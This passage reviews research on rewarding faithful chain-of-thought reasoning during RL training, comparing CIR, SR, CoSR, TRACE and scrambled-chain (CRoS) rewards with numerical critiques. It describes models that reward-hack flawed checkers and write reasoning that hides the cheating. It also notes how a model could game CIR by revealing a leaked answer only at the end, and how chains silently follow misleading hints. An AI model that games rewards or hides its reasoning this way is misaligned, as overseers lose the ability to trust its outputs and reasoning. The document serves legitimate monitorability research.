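At τ = 0.1, only answers that the model already predicts well earn a noticeable reward. At τ = 1, reducing the loss from 4 to 3 adds 0.03, while reducing it from 1.1 to 0.1 adds 0.57. At τ = 100, reducing the loss by one nat adds about 0.01 whatever the starting loss. If this were the only reward, GRPO's normalization would cancel the small scale, and training would behave as it does with the average log-probability. When the likelihood reward is added to other terms, the scale does not cancel, so a large τ makes the likelihood term almost irrelevant.

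Sahoo's reward is such a sum, with weights of 0.4 for how close the answer is to the right number, 0.25 for likelihood, 0.2 for reasoning quality and 0.15 for agreement between the reasoning and the answer. The likelihood term scores the model's own text and uses temperatures of 100 for the whole response, 80 for the reasoning and 60 for the answer. Under the published formula, reducing the answer's loss from 2 nats to 1 adds only about 0.001 to the total reward. Sahoo observes that the model quickly maximized the likelihood term, but at these temperatures the term starts close to its maximum.

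The measure of reasoning quality depends only on surface features of the text. It gives higher scores to responses of about 100 words that contain mathematical symbols and step words such as "first". Sahoo notes that a model can insert such words without reasoning. The added reward can more than make up for a slightly wrong answer, because the closeness score lowers the reward by only 0.03 for answering 90 when the right answer is 100, while a full score for step words adds 0.06.

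Sahoo trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 problems from GSM8K and tested it on 100 others. Accuracy was 40% with a correctness reward plus a small bonus for format, 28% with the four-part reward, and 33% with each of two schedules that moved from one reward to the other. These results are weak evidence against the four-part reward, because each comes from a single run and the 12-point gap between it and the correctness reward has a p-value of about 0.07. The paper is also inconsistent about when the schedules changed rewards, giving steps 50 to 150 in the text but steps 3 to 7 in the published settings. If the settings are right, one of the mixed runs used the correctness reward for nearly all of its 200 steps and still scored seven points below the run that used it throughout, so differences of that size could be chance.

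Rewarding the likelihood of a model's own text can do more damage when the term has a noticeable effect. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus equal to the geometric mean probability of the response's tokens under a reference model, the τ = 1 form. Only responses that earned a positive reward from a verifier received the bonus. The typical token probability rose from 0.22 to 0.51, while a rating of response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became highly repetitive. Repeated text is easy to predict, so each repetition raises the average probability. When the reward scores a fixed reference answer instead, the model cannot pad the scored text to raise the average, although it can still change the reasoning before it.

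## Paying for reasoning that the answer depends on

The likelihood rewards can give a chain of thought a high score even if the model's answer was already determined before it wrote the chain. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by researchers at Stanford University, introduces two scores to identify chains that the model does not use or that a reader cannot follow. The researchers add each score to a correctness reward.

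### Two tests of a chain

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its chain. Once the model has written a chain of n tokens and an answer, a program cuts the chain off after k tokens and computes p_k, the probability that the model gives to that same answer at that point. It compares p_k with p_n, the probability after the full chain, and averages over all the cuts:

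CIR = (1/n) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_n)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, giving this answer or giving another one, so for probabilities a and b

JS(a, b) = h((a + b)/2) − [h(a) + h(b)]/2, where h(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a)

The divergence is zero when a and b are equal. Its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The researchers do not state which base they use.

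The table gives an example with five cuts and base-2 logarithms. Each cell shows the probability of the model's final answer, with the divergence in brackets.

| Share of the chain kept | Settled early | Built up steadily | Settled at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.85 (0.004) | 0.10 (0.531) | 0.10 (0.531) |
| 40% | 0.90 (0) | 0.30 (0.296) | 0.10 (0.531) |
| 60% | 0.90 (0) | 0.50 (0.147) | 0.10 (0.531) |
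| 80% | 0.90 (0) | 0.70 (0.047) | 0.10 (0.531) |
| 100% | 0.90 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.90 (0) |
| CIR | 0.001 | 0.204 | 0.425 |

If these were three right answers to one question, DRER would give them the same reasoning score, because that score depends only on the end of the chain. CIR is almost zero for the first chain, since the model would have given the same answer after a fifth of the text. CIR is twice as high for the last chain as for the steady one. A late jump can come from a calculation whose result appears only in the final step or from a chain that rambles and then states an answer, and CIR does not distinguish the two.

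Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get an answer from the reasoning chain alone. A program first deletes every exact copy of the model's answer from the chain. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then follows the remaining reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Scores from GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals, so the choice of second model made little difference.

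SR is a lenient test. The formula does not require the matching answers to be right, or even to be the first model's answer. A chain can also pass with steps missing if GPT-4o-mini can fill them in.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes three properties that a trustworthy chain should have. A chain is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the question adds no information about the answer beyond what the chain provides, and necessary if changing the chain changes the answer. A chain can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a justification written after the fact may be sufficient but not necessary. CIR measures necessity, while SR, despite its name, is closest to a measure of completeness.

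Jia and colleagues also found that CIR, which measures necessity by removing text, can give misleading results. They compared two models on science questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. According to judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its chains and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet hiding the chain changed the answer probabilities less for Qwen3-8B. This is a reason for caution when comparing different models by CIR, but it doesn't prove the measure wrong, because a chain can acknowledge a hint without the answer depending on that chain.

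### What outcome rewards did on 40 tasks

The Stanford researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates and checks, including matrix rotation, small sudokus and geometry. The reward depended only on the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

Some reasoning chains lost nearly all their content. On the sudoku task, the trained model wrote one sentence restating the rules and then gave a grid. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, another number puzzle, wrote only "reasoning process here", copied from the formatting example in the prompt.

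By these counts, neither measure fell on more than half of the tasks. Both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome rewards can therefore produce reasoning chains that the model uses, probably where it cannot find the answer any other way.

However, a chain of reasoning can be wrong even when the model uses it to reach its answer. In one sample, the trained MATH model had to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model described it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5, so an outcome reward gives the solution full reward.

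To test whether the chains helped on the other tasks, the researchers trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average 5.3 points less accurate than those that answered directly. On tasks where either measure ended higher, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that low scores identify chains the model did not need.

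Reasoning may still be useful for those tasks. For eight of them, the researchers had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write worked solutions as if for a student. They fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then ran the usual reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate final scores.

| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
| --- | --- | --- |
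| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of solutions. The small model had apparently never found a useful way to reason about these puzzles, so reinforcement learning had no good reasoning to reinforce. The solutions also taught it how to solve the puzzles, so greater dependence on its chain of thought does not explain all of the gain in accuracy.

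### Adding each measure to the reward

Worked solutions need a stronger model to write them. The alternative in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* is to reward the measures directly, with one of two combined rewards:

R = task score + α·SR

R = task score + β·CIR

To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR from ten segments of the chain instead of cutting at every token. For SR, which requires two calls to GPT-4o-mini per rollout, they used four rollouts per question instead of eight. Neither reward has a gate, and after trying several weights, the researchers preferred α = 1 and β = 1.

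Both measures rose, and rewarding one generally raised the other. Final accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training on the outcome alone. In one set of curves, the CIR reward appeared to reduce accuracy slightly, so the researchers ran three more seeds with β = 0.8. These runs matched the final accuracy of the outcome-only run, which had learned faster at first. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the SR runs, so the evidence that SR leaves accuracy unchanged is weaker.

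A similar combination failed in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), which rewards a chain of reasoning when several other models can follow it to a consistent answer. When the researchers weighted this score and correctness equally in training Qwen3-14B, the score rose slowly and correctness stopped improving. The models and tasks differ from those in the Stanford experiments, so it is hard to say why the results also differ.

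With a weight of 1, SR is at the limit of the rule for safe weights. A wrong answer with sufficient reasoning gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer without it. For a group of four rollouts, one of each kind, the rewards and advantages are as follows.

| Answer | SR | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

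The update neither encourages the second rollout nor discourages the third. Partial credit worsens the problem, because ReasoningGym scores answers from 0 to 1. A half-correct answer with sufficient reasoning gets a reward of 1.5, more than a fully correct answer without sufficient reasoning.

CIR is always below 1, so a fully correct answer still gets a higher reward than a completely wrong one. With partial credit, though, a worse answer can get the higher reward here too. An answer that scores 0.7 gets a reward of 0.70 if it comes from the early-settled chain in the first table, while an answer that scores 0.3 gets 0.73 if it comes from the chain that settled at the end.

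CIR is also computed from the answer the model gave, whether or not that answer is right. A chain that strongly supports a wrong answer scores badly under DRER but can score as well as a sound chain under CIR. If every answer in a group is wrong, the CIR update still favours the answers that depend most on their chains. The researchers report that on tasks where the untrained model was almost always wrong, the chains became more concrete but neither reward reliably improved accuracy, as one would expect from a reward that contains no information about the right answer.

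Like DRER's score, CIR can rise without any improvement in the chains. This happens if the model gets worse at answering from an incomplete chain, which lowers p_k.

### A stricter test of sufficiency

A model could raise SR by copying the question into its chain, because GPT-4o-mini would then have the question in both conditions and would probably give the same answer. The researchers therefore built a stricter test, SR−, which removes the answer and every restatement or paraphrase of the question from the chain before GPT-4o-mini reads it. They kept SR as the reward and used SR− only for evaluation.

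SR− rose during training too, so copying the question cannot explain the whole improvement. The stricter test may even be too strict, because repeating part of the question is sometimes necessary. For example, if a puzzle asks for several operations on a matrix, a reader cannot follow the working unless the chain writes out the starting matrix.

However, SR− does not check whether the working is right. In one sample from a model trained with the SR reward, the task is to find how many swaps make the string 11111000000 alternate between 0s and 1s. The chain tries two patterns, gets ten swaps for each, and gives −1 as the answer because of the tie, although three swaps would be enough. In another sample, the chain adds two hexadecimal numbers and gets 0x45befea53, but gives −0xa as the answer. If a program deleted −0xa, GPT-4o-mini would probably arrive at 0x45befea53 with or without the question,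 and SR would be 1 even though the trained model had answered −0xa.

The researchers also had a language model check chains for concrete steps, explicit calculations and varied wording, all of which a chain can have even if its calculations are wrong. Chains from models trained with the new rewards contained more steps and calculations than those from the models trained on worked solutions, but their wording was less varied.

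### Rewarding steps whose removal changes the answer

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, test whether an answer depends on a reasoning step by removing that step and keeping the rest. If the answer changes, they call the step necessary. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, only 0.1% of its steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks.

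They attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with the ReasoningGym results. But two of their three examples are distilled DeepSeek models, which learned by imitating R1's solutions. Those two fit the Stanford finding that training on worked solutions from a stronger model makes a model depend more on its chain of thought.

Basu and Chakraborty propose a reward called Contrastive Step Reinforcement (CoSR). During training, it drops a random step from the reasoning chain, then rewards the model if the answer changes and penalizes it if the answer stays the same. A second version, LC-CoSR, adds a constraint meant to keep the chain's influence on the answer from falling too low. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one pass through 200 GSM8K problems.

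| Method | Training signal | Average reward | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | Correctness | −0.343 | 1.5 |
| CoSR | Step necessity | −0.141 | 4.8 |
| LC-CoSR | Step necessity with the constraint | −0.129 | 5.2 |

Basu and Chakraborty interpret the higher rewards as a sign that training can directly increase dependence on individual steps. The table is weak evidence for this, because the methods train on different signals and the comparison includes neither accuracy nor the share of necessary steps after training. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that the experiment is small and that the share of necessary steps after training still needs to be measured.

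However, the constraint never took effect. Basu and Chakraborty required the KL divergence between the model's answer probabilities with and without the dropped step to stay above −0.05, but KL divergence is never negative, so the requirement was always met. The divergence is zero when the step makes no difference, and during training it was about 0.0000035, so dropping a step hardly affected the answer. The gap between −0.141 and −0.129 is therefore probably due to chance.

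CoSR could also discourage a model from checking its work. Suppose a chain solves a problem in two independent ways and gets the same result. Removing any one step leaves the other solution intact, so the answer stays the same and the model is penalised. Basu and Chakraborty recognise that redundant reasoning lowers their necessity score, but argue that it cannot explain a score as low as GPT-5.4's, which would require about a thousand separate routes to the answer. That is a fair defence of the measurement, but the reward still penalises a second solution.

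### Using early answers to detect cheating

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, also cut chains short, but to catch models that exploit a flaw in the reward while writing innocent-looking reasoning. Their method, TRACE, is unrelated to the argument-structure reward of the same name. It cuts a chain at several points, makes the model answer at each one, and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the chain kept. A model that takes a shortcut can earn the reward with only a small share of the chain, so its score is high.

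If the checker accepts only the final answer in the first table, the early-settled chain has an area of about 0.89, the steady one 0.50 and the late one 0.26, so in this example a high TRACE score corresponds to a low CIR. However, TRACE counts any answer that earns the reward, including a wrong one that gets past a faulty checker. The likelihood curves in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* did not capture such wrong answers.

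Wang and colleagues trained models in environments with deliberate flaws. In mathematics, either the prompt disguised the right answer as a problem number, or the checker accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution, or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". TRACE flagged a response if its score exceeded the model's average before reinforcement learning.

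The baseline was a larger language model that checked the reasoning chains for signs of cheating. One test used a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use leaked answers, and gave it problems with and without them. The detection score, F1, combines the share of cheating responses that a method flags with the share of flagged responses that are cheating.

| Task | TRACE | Language model reading the chain |
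| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Nearly 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

These flaws were easy to exploit, which suits TRACE because it looks for early success. It would have more trouble detecting a shortcut that takes as much work as the real task. It can also raise false alarms when a model keeps writing long after it has solved an easy problem.

*Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that if the leaked answer is still in the prompt, a model that succeeds early may be reading it there. Early success therefore does not mean that the chain itself reveals the shortcut. It is enough to detect cheating, but an auditor who wants to know what the written reasoning reveals needs to hide the leaked answer first.

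Wang and colleagues did not test penalizing high TRACE scores during training. They expect that a model trained this way would learn to cheat in a way that shows only after the full chain. Rewarding CIR creates a similar incentive. A model that has read a leaked answer could write something else first and use the answer only in its last lines, which would give it the high CIR of a chain that settles on its answer late. Yu and colleagues later found that models can exploit CIR when it is part of the reward.

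Jia and colleagues change how the model learns from the reward, not the reward itself. In CoT Gradient, the most successful of their four methods, the model generates responses and receives rewards as usual, but only the token positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the parameter updates. This is meant to strengthen the route from the question through the chain to the answer, rather than the route that skips the chain.

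The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing tests it could see. With ordinary training, the model learned to store the expected outputs in a table instead of fixing the program, and its chain of thought almost never mentioned this. With CoT Gradient, the model still cheated and passed only about 32% of hidden tests, as it did with the other methods, but its chain of thought mentioned the cheating far more often.

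The effect also extended to a form of cheating absent from the model's training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems, then added wrong hints to the test questions. The model trained with CoT Gradient matched the ordinarily trained model in accuracy without hints, and both followed wrong hints about equally often. When the CoT Gradient model followed a wrong hint, about 90% of its reasoning chains reflected the hint at least implicitly. That rate declined over training for the ordinarily trained model.

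## Scrambling the reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it

Cutting a chain of thought (CoT) short breaks the argument, but it also removes information, so a drop in the answer's probability may only reflect the missing text. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs (CRoS), a score that keeps every step and changes only the order. They compared it with rewards based on cutting chains short or planting errors in them, and found that models exploited those rewards even though each was given only for correct answers.

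### How the scramble score works

A program treats each non-empty line of the chain as a step and shuffles the lines twice. It then computes how likely the model's answer is after the original chain and after each shuffled one. The score is

F = ℓ(original chain) − average of ℓ(shuffled chain)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the question and the chain. A high score means that the answer becomes much less likely when the steps are out of order.

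A random shuffle can leave most of a chain in place, so the program rejects mild ones. It measures disorder with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares every pair of steps:

τ = (pairs still in order − pairs now reversed) / all pairs

τ is 1 for an unchanged chain and −1 for a fully reversed one. The program searches for shuffles with a τ of at most 0.3, which in a four-step chain means reversing at least three of the six pairs of steps. Chains with fewer than four steps get no score.

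A frozen copy of the model from before training computes these probabilities. Because that copy never changes, the model being trained cannot raise its score by getting worse at answering from an altered chain, as it can with CIR, the score based on cutting chains short. But the score therefore measures whether order matters to the original model, and the trained model may use its chains differently.

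### Why ranks replace the raw scores

The raw scores vary in scale from one question to another, depending on how confident the frozen model is. Yu and colleagues therefore rank the correct responses in each group by F and convert the ranks to evenly spaced values from −1 to 1:

ρ = 2(rank − 1)/(n − 1) − 1

Here n is the number of correct responses, and rank 1 is the lowest score. If only one response is correct, ρ is 0. The full reward is

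R = c + 0.2f + 0.3cρ

where c is correctness and f is 1 for a valid format and 0 otherwise. The last term has a hard gate.

Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct and all eight have a valid format. The table shows the calculation.

| Rollout | ℓ, original | ℓ, shuffled (average) | F | ρ | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, correct | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.2 | +1.23 |
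| B, correct | −0.20 | −1.20 | 1.00 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.83 |
| C, correct | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.9 | +0.64 |
| Each of five wrong rollouts | – | – | – | – | 0.2 | −0.74 |

Without the ranking term, each correct rollout would have an advantage of +1.29. The ranking shifts credit from C to B, but the group's mean reward stays the same because the values of ρ always add up to zero.

Ranking also discards the size of the differences. A scores 0.14 higher than C, and B scores 0.85 higher than A, but each gap adds 0.3 to the reward. If a group has only two correct responses, their rewards differ by 0.6 even when their scores differ by 0.001. As with GRPO's standardization, noise can then affect the reward as much as a real difference.

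Since ρ can be negative, the gate alone does not ensure that right answers earn more than wrong ones. At a weight of 1 instead of 0.3, rollout C would earn only its format reward of 0.2, the same as a wrong answer, and training would discourage both equally. This may be why the larger weight did worse. Averaged over five difficulty levels on unseen tasks, accuracy was 41.3% with ranks at a weight of 0.3, 39.8% with ranks at a weight of 1, and 38.0% with the outcome reward. Raw scores at a weight of 1 gave 34.5%. Raw scores have no fixed limits, so they can outweigh correctness on some questions and hardly matter on others.

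### How models exploited the rival rewards

Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Google with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym. One kind asks about relationships between siblings, friends and colleagues, and the other is Survo, in which the model fills in a grid to match given row and column sums. They compared CRoS with four other measures, each added to the outcome reward for correct responses only. Besides CIR and SR, which tests whether a reader can get the answer from the chain alone, these were:

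- Early Answering, which makes the model answer after 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the steps and scores the share of those answers that differ from the final one.
- Adding Mistakes, which inserts a wrong conclusion at one of five points, lets the model continue, and scores how often the final answer changes.

The table gives the average and median lengths of the chains in tokens, and accuracy in percent.

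| Training | Average length | Median length | Accuracy, trained tasks | Accuracy, unseen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,331 | 736 | 2.0 | 37.0 |
| Outcome reward | 1,890 | 972 | 34.5 | 41.8 |
| With Early Answering | 350 | 286 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| With CIR | 316 | 264 | 32.5 | 34.2 |
| With Adding Mistakes | 754 | 645 | 34.5 | 43.0 |
| With SR | Not reported | Not reported | 31.0 | 43.8 |
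| With CRoS | 1,762 | 822 | 34.5 | 46.8 |

The two rewards based on truncating chains, Early Answering and CIR, made chains far shorter and less informative. According to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model used as a judge, 27% of chains under Early Answering and 30% under CIR explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% under CRoS. It rated 41% of steps under Early Answering and 31% under CIR as informative, compared with 52% under the outcome reward.

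These rewards favour short chains because they penalize anything written after the answer is clear. If a chain reaches the answer only in its last step, all five early answers may differ from the final one, giving an Early Answering score of 1. If the model instead reaches the answer halfway through and spends the rest checking it, the answers at 60% and 80% will probably match the final one, lowering the score to 0.6. CIR penalizes checking in the same way, using probabilities instead of answers.

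Yu and colleagues add that a model can raise its score by writing reasoning so uninformative that it has to guess. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of guessing the right answer at every point in a vague chain. When the final guess is right, each early guess differs from it 70% of the time, so the average score is 0.7. With a weight of 1, the lucky guess gets an average reward of 1.7, compared with 1.6 for the checked solution above. The gate withholds the bonus from wrong guesses, but training still favours the lucky guess over the sound solution when both appear in the same group.

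This explanation does not apply to CIR, which would be zero if the answer's probability were 0.3 at every point. CIR rewards a chain for keeping the answer unlikely until the end. Its last cut removes the final tenth of the chain, about 32 tokens of a 316-token chain, which is plenty of room to state an answer.

Adding SR to the CIR reward partly reversed the damage. Average length rose from 316 to 1,376 tokens, and accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 34.2% to 38.2%, still below the accuracy with the outcome reward alone. The partial recovery makes sense because a chain that omits the working is unlikely to lead another reader to a consistent answer.

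The Adding Mistakes reward is highest when a planted error changes the answer, so a model loses reward if it notices the error and corrects it. With this reward, 12% of chains contained words such as "wait" or "actually", which Yu and colleagues use as a sign of self-correction, compared with 18% under the outcome reward. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, 31% of steps were trial calculations, compared with 80% under the outcome reward and 74% under CRoS.

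Models often correct planted errors when nothing discourages them from doing so. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, add three-digit numbers, then altered a single step of its working and let it continue. In a hand-labelled sample of 60 continuations, the model openly corrected the error in 73.3% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. Adding Mistakes penalizes a model for correcting the error and rewards it for carrying the error through.

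Their results also suggest that altering a chain may hide a model's dependence on a step it normally relies on. When Kang and colleagues changed the model's internal activations in its middle layers, where it might no longer be able to adjust, the model usually gave the answer that followed from the altered number. It did so less often when they changed the text itself. They conclude that the model can detect an altered step and switch to another way of reaching the answer. Shuffling could cause a similar switch.

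A gate prevented none of this exploitation, because among correct responses, training still favours the chain that is easiest to disrupt.

Yu and colleagues attribute the exploitation to the rival scores' sensitivity to changes in content. They inserted one sentence that gave away the answer and moved it to different places in a reasoning chain. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 for Early Answering, from 0.36 to 0.54 for Adding Mistakes, and from 0.07 to 0.12 for CRoS. But the scores have different scales. The highest CRoS score was about 70% above the lowest, compared with 50% for Adding Mistakes, so this test does not show that CRoS is the less sensitive of the two.

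### How much accuracy improved

CRoS scored 46.8% on five unseen logic and number puzzles, compared with 41.8% for the outcome reward and 34.2% for CIR. Each figure comes from 500 problems and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference between any two has a standard error of about 3.1 points if the errors are independent. The 95% interval for CRoS's five-point lead over the outcome reward therefore runs from about −1 to 11 points. CIR's score is 7.6 points below the outcome reward's, a difference of about two and a half standard errors.

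Yu and colleagues also ran a larger test with 2,500 problems at each difficulty level. The table gives the percentage accuracy on unseen tasks for both tests.

| Difficulty | Outcome, 500 problems | CRoS, 500 problems | Outcome, 2,500 problems | CRoS, 2,500 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 41.8 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 44.9 |
| Easy | 55.6 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| Medium-easy | 42.8 | 44.2 | 42.2 | 43.4 |
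| Medium-hard | 30.8 | 36.6 | 34.2 | 33.0 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 22.2 | 19.1 | 23.2 |

In the larger test, the CRoS model's lead at the default difficulty shrank to 1.3 points, less than its standard error of 1.4. Its lead averaged 1.7 points over all five levels, with a standard error of about 0.6, so it is probably slightly better on these tasks. Yu and colleagues say its advantage grows on harder problems. The smaller test's results fit that claim, but in the larger test CRoS led by 3.0 points on easy problems and trailed by 1.2 on medium-hard ones. CIR's deficit did not shrink in the larger test, where it scored 35.4% at the default difficulty, 8.2 points below the outcome reward.

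Results from sampling many answers per problem also suggest a small lead. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, and CoT-Pass@K also requires a judge model to accept the reasoning. The table gives both in percent at the default difficulty.

| Measure | Untrained | Outcome reward | CRoS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@1 | 36.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Pass@64 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
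| Pass@128 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| CoT-Pass@1 | 15.3 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| CoT-Pass@128 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

Given 128 attempts, the untrained model did as well as the one trained with CRoS, so training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The outcome-trained model did slightly worse than both.

CRoS produced more correct answers, but the reasoning behind them was no more likely to be sound. Dividing CoT-Pass@1 by Pass@1 gives the share of correct answers with accepted reasoning, which is about 42% for all three models. Yu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the CoT-Pass@K results as evidence of better reasoning.

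On a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, accuracy averaged 53.6% over the five difficulty levels with CRoS and 50.6% with the outcome reward, though CRoS was 1.4 points worse on the hardest level. At the default difficulty, CRoS led by 2.0 points in the main test but by 8.2 points in Pass@1, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. CRoS did improve the reasoning on this model. The judge accepted the reasoning for 51% of correct answers with CRoS, compared with 46% with the outcome reward and 54% with Adding Mistakes.

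Testing more problems reduces the error from the choice of questions, but not the variation between training runs, and Yu and colleagues give no results from repeated runs. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show why that matters. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation, with the reward

R = c(1 + 0.3d)

where d measures whether the decision changes when a program cuts the reasoning short. Their measure of decision quality, macro-F1, was 0.549 with this reward, 0.520 with a reward for accuracy alone and 0.536 before training. Those differences were no larger than the differences between runs with the same reward and different random seeds. The 1.7-point lead for CRoS could have the same explanation.

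### Why an earlier experiment found no loss with CIR

Adding CIR lowered accuracy in Yu and colleagues' main experiment, but *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that it left final accuracy about the same. The table compares the two experiments.

| | Stanford experiment | Yu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main model | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-Instruct |
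| Answers that earn the CIR reward | All | Correct only |
| Length limit | 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 4,096 tokens per response |
| Tasks used to measure accuracy | Those in training | Those in training and five others |

Most of the disagreement disappears if we compare only results on the training tasks, where Yu and colleagues' model scored 32.5% with CIR and 34.5% with the outcome reward, a difference of four problems out of 200. The large loss appeared only on unseen tasks, which the Stanford researchers did not test. A model can learn to solve one kind of puzzle with very little writing and still need to write out its reasoning on another.

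Whether CIR does worse than the outcome reward on unseen tasks also depends on the training data. When Yu and colleagues trained only on Survo, CIR scored 43.4% on these tasks and the outcome reward scored 39.2%. When they trained on five kinds of game, CIR scored 39.2% and the outcome reward scored 40.8%. CIR did clearly worse with only one of the three training sets, and these comparisons again use single runs of each method.

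The form of the reward matters too. Both experiments mainly used CIR's raw score at a weight of about 1. When Yu and colleagues gave CIR the same ranking and 0.3 weight as CRoS, its accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 34.2% to 39.4%, less than one standard error below the outcome reward's 41.8%. Over all five difficulty levels, this version averaged 34.1%, compared with 38.0% for the outcome reward, so the changes reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

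CIR also affected the chains differently in the two experiments. In the Stanford experiments it led to more concrete steps and calculations, while Yu and colleagues' chains lost most of their content. This may be because the chains differed in length to begin with. On several Stanford tasks, the outcome reward had reduced chains to a sentence or two, and in the Stanford 1.5-billion-parameter model, longer chains tended to have higher CIR (a correlation of 0.7). A model with such short chains can raise CIR by writing out some working. Gemma's chains were already long, so it could raise CIR by deleting whatever came after the answer was clear.

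The gate probably does not explain the conflict. Yu and colleagues' reward was stricter because it ignored wrong answers, yet they still found more damage. No one has trained both models on the same tasks with and without a gate, which would settle the question.

### More acknowledged hints, but also more sycophancy

Yu and colleagues also tested whether chains reveal when a hint has influenced the answer. They took problems from 27 ReasoningGym tasks and added hints that suggested a wrong answer. They presented the hints as coming from the user, the grading code, the question's metadata or unauthorized access to the system. When a model switched from its correct answer to the hinted one, Gemini-2.5-Flash judged whether the chain acknowledged the hint.

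In one example, the question asks for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips. The right answer is 0.234375, but the metadata gives 0.24609375. The model trained with Adding Mistakes wrote the correct product, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but stated that it equals 0.24609375. The CRoS model calculated 0.234375, noted that the metadata had a different value, and then gave the metadata's answer. Both models were wrong, but a reader can see the source of the CRoS model's mistake.

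CRoS raised the share of acknowledged hints from 20.2% before training to 34.0%. It also doubled sycophancy, which here means going along with hints. If the sycophancy rate is the share of answers that switch to the hint, multiplying it by the share of unacknowledged hints gives a rough estimate of how often a model follows a hint without acknowledging it. The table shows the acknowledgment rate, the sycophancy rate and this estimate in percent, followed by the refusal rate on AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it should.

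| Training | Acknowledged hints | Sycophancy | Hints followed silently (estimate) | Refusals on AbstentionBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.2 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 70.2 |
| Outcome reward | 18.8 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 68.7 |
| With CIR | 10.7 | 19.1 | 17.1 | 67.1 |
| With CRoS | 34.0 | 21.8 | 14.4 | 64.9 |

By this estimate, the CRoS model silently follows hints more often than the untrained model, even though it acknowledges a larger share of them. Someone reading its chains would catch more of the influenced answers but also miss more.

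The improvement in acknowledgement held up under stricter judging. When Yu and colleagues counted only chains that named the source of the hint, the acknowledgement rate was 26.0% with CRoS and 13.3% with the outcome reward. Acknowledgement also varied greatly by type of hint. With CRoS, it was 65.0% for hints about unauthorized access but only 13.0% for hints from the user.

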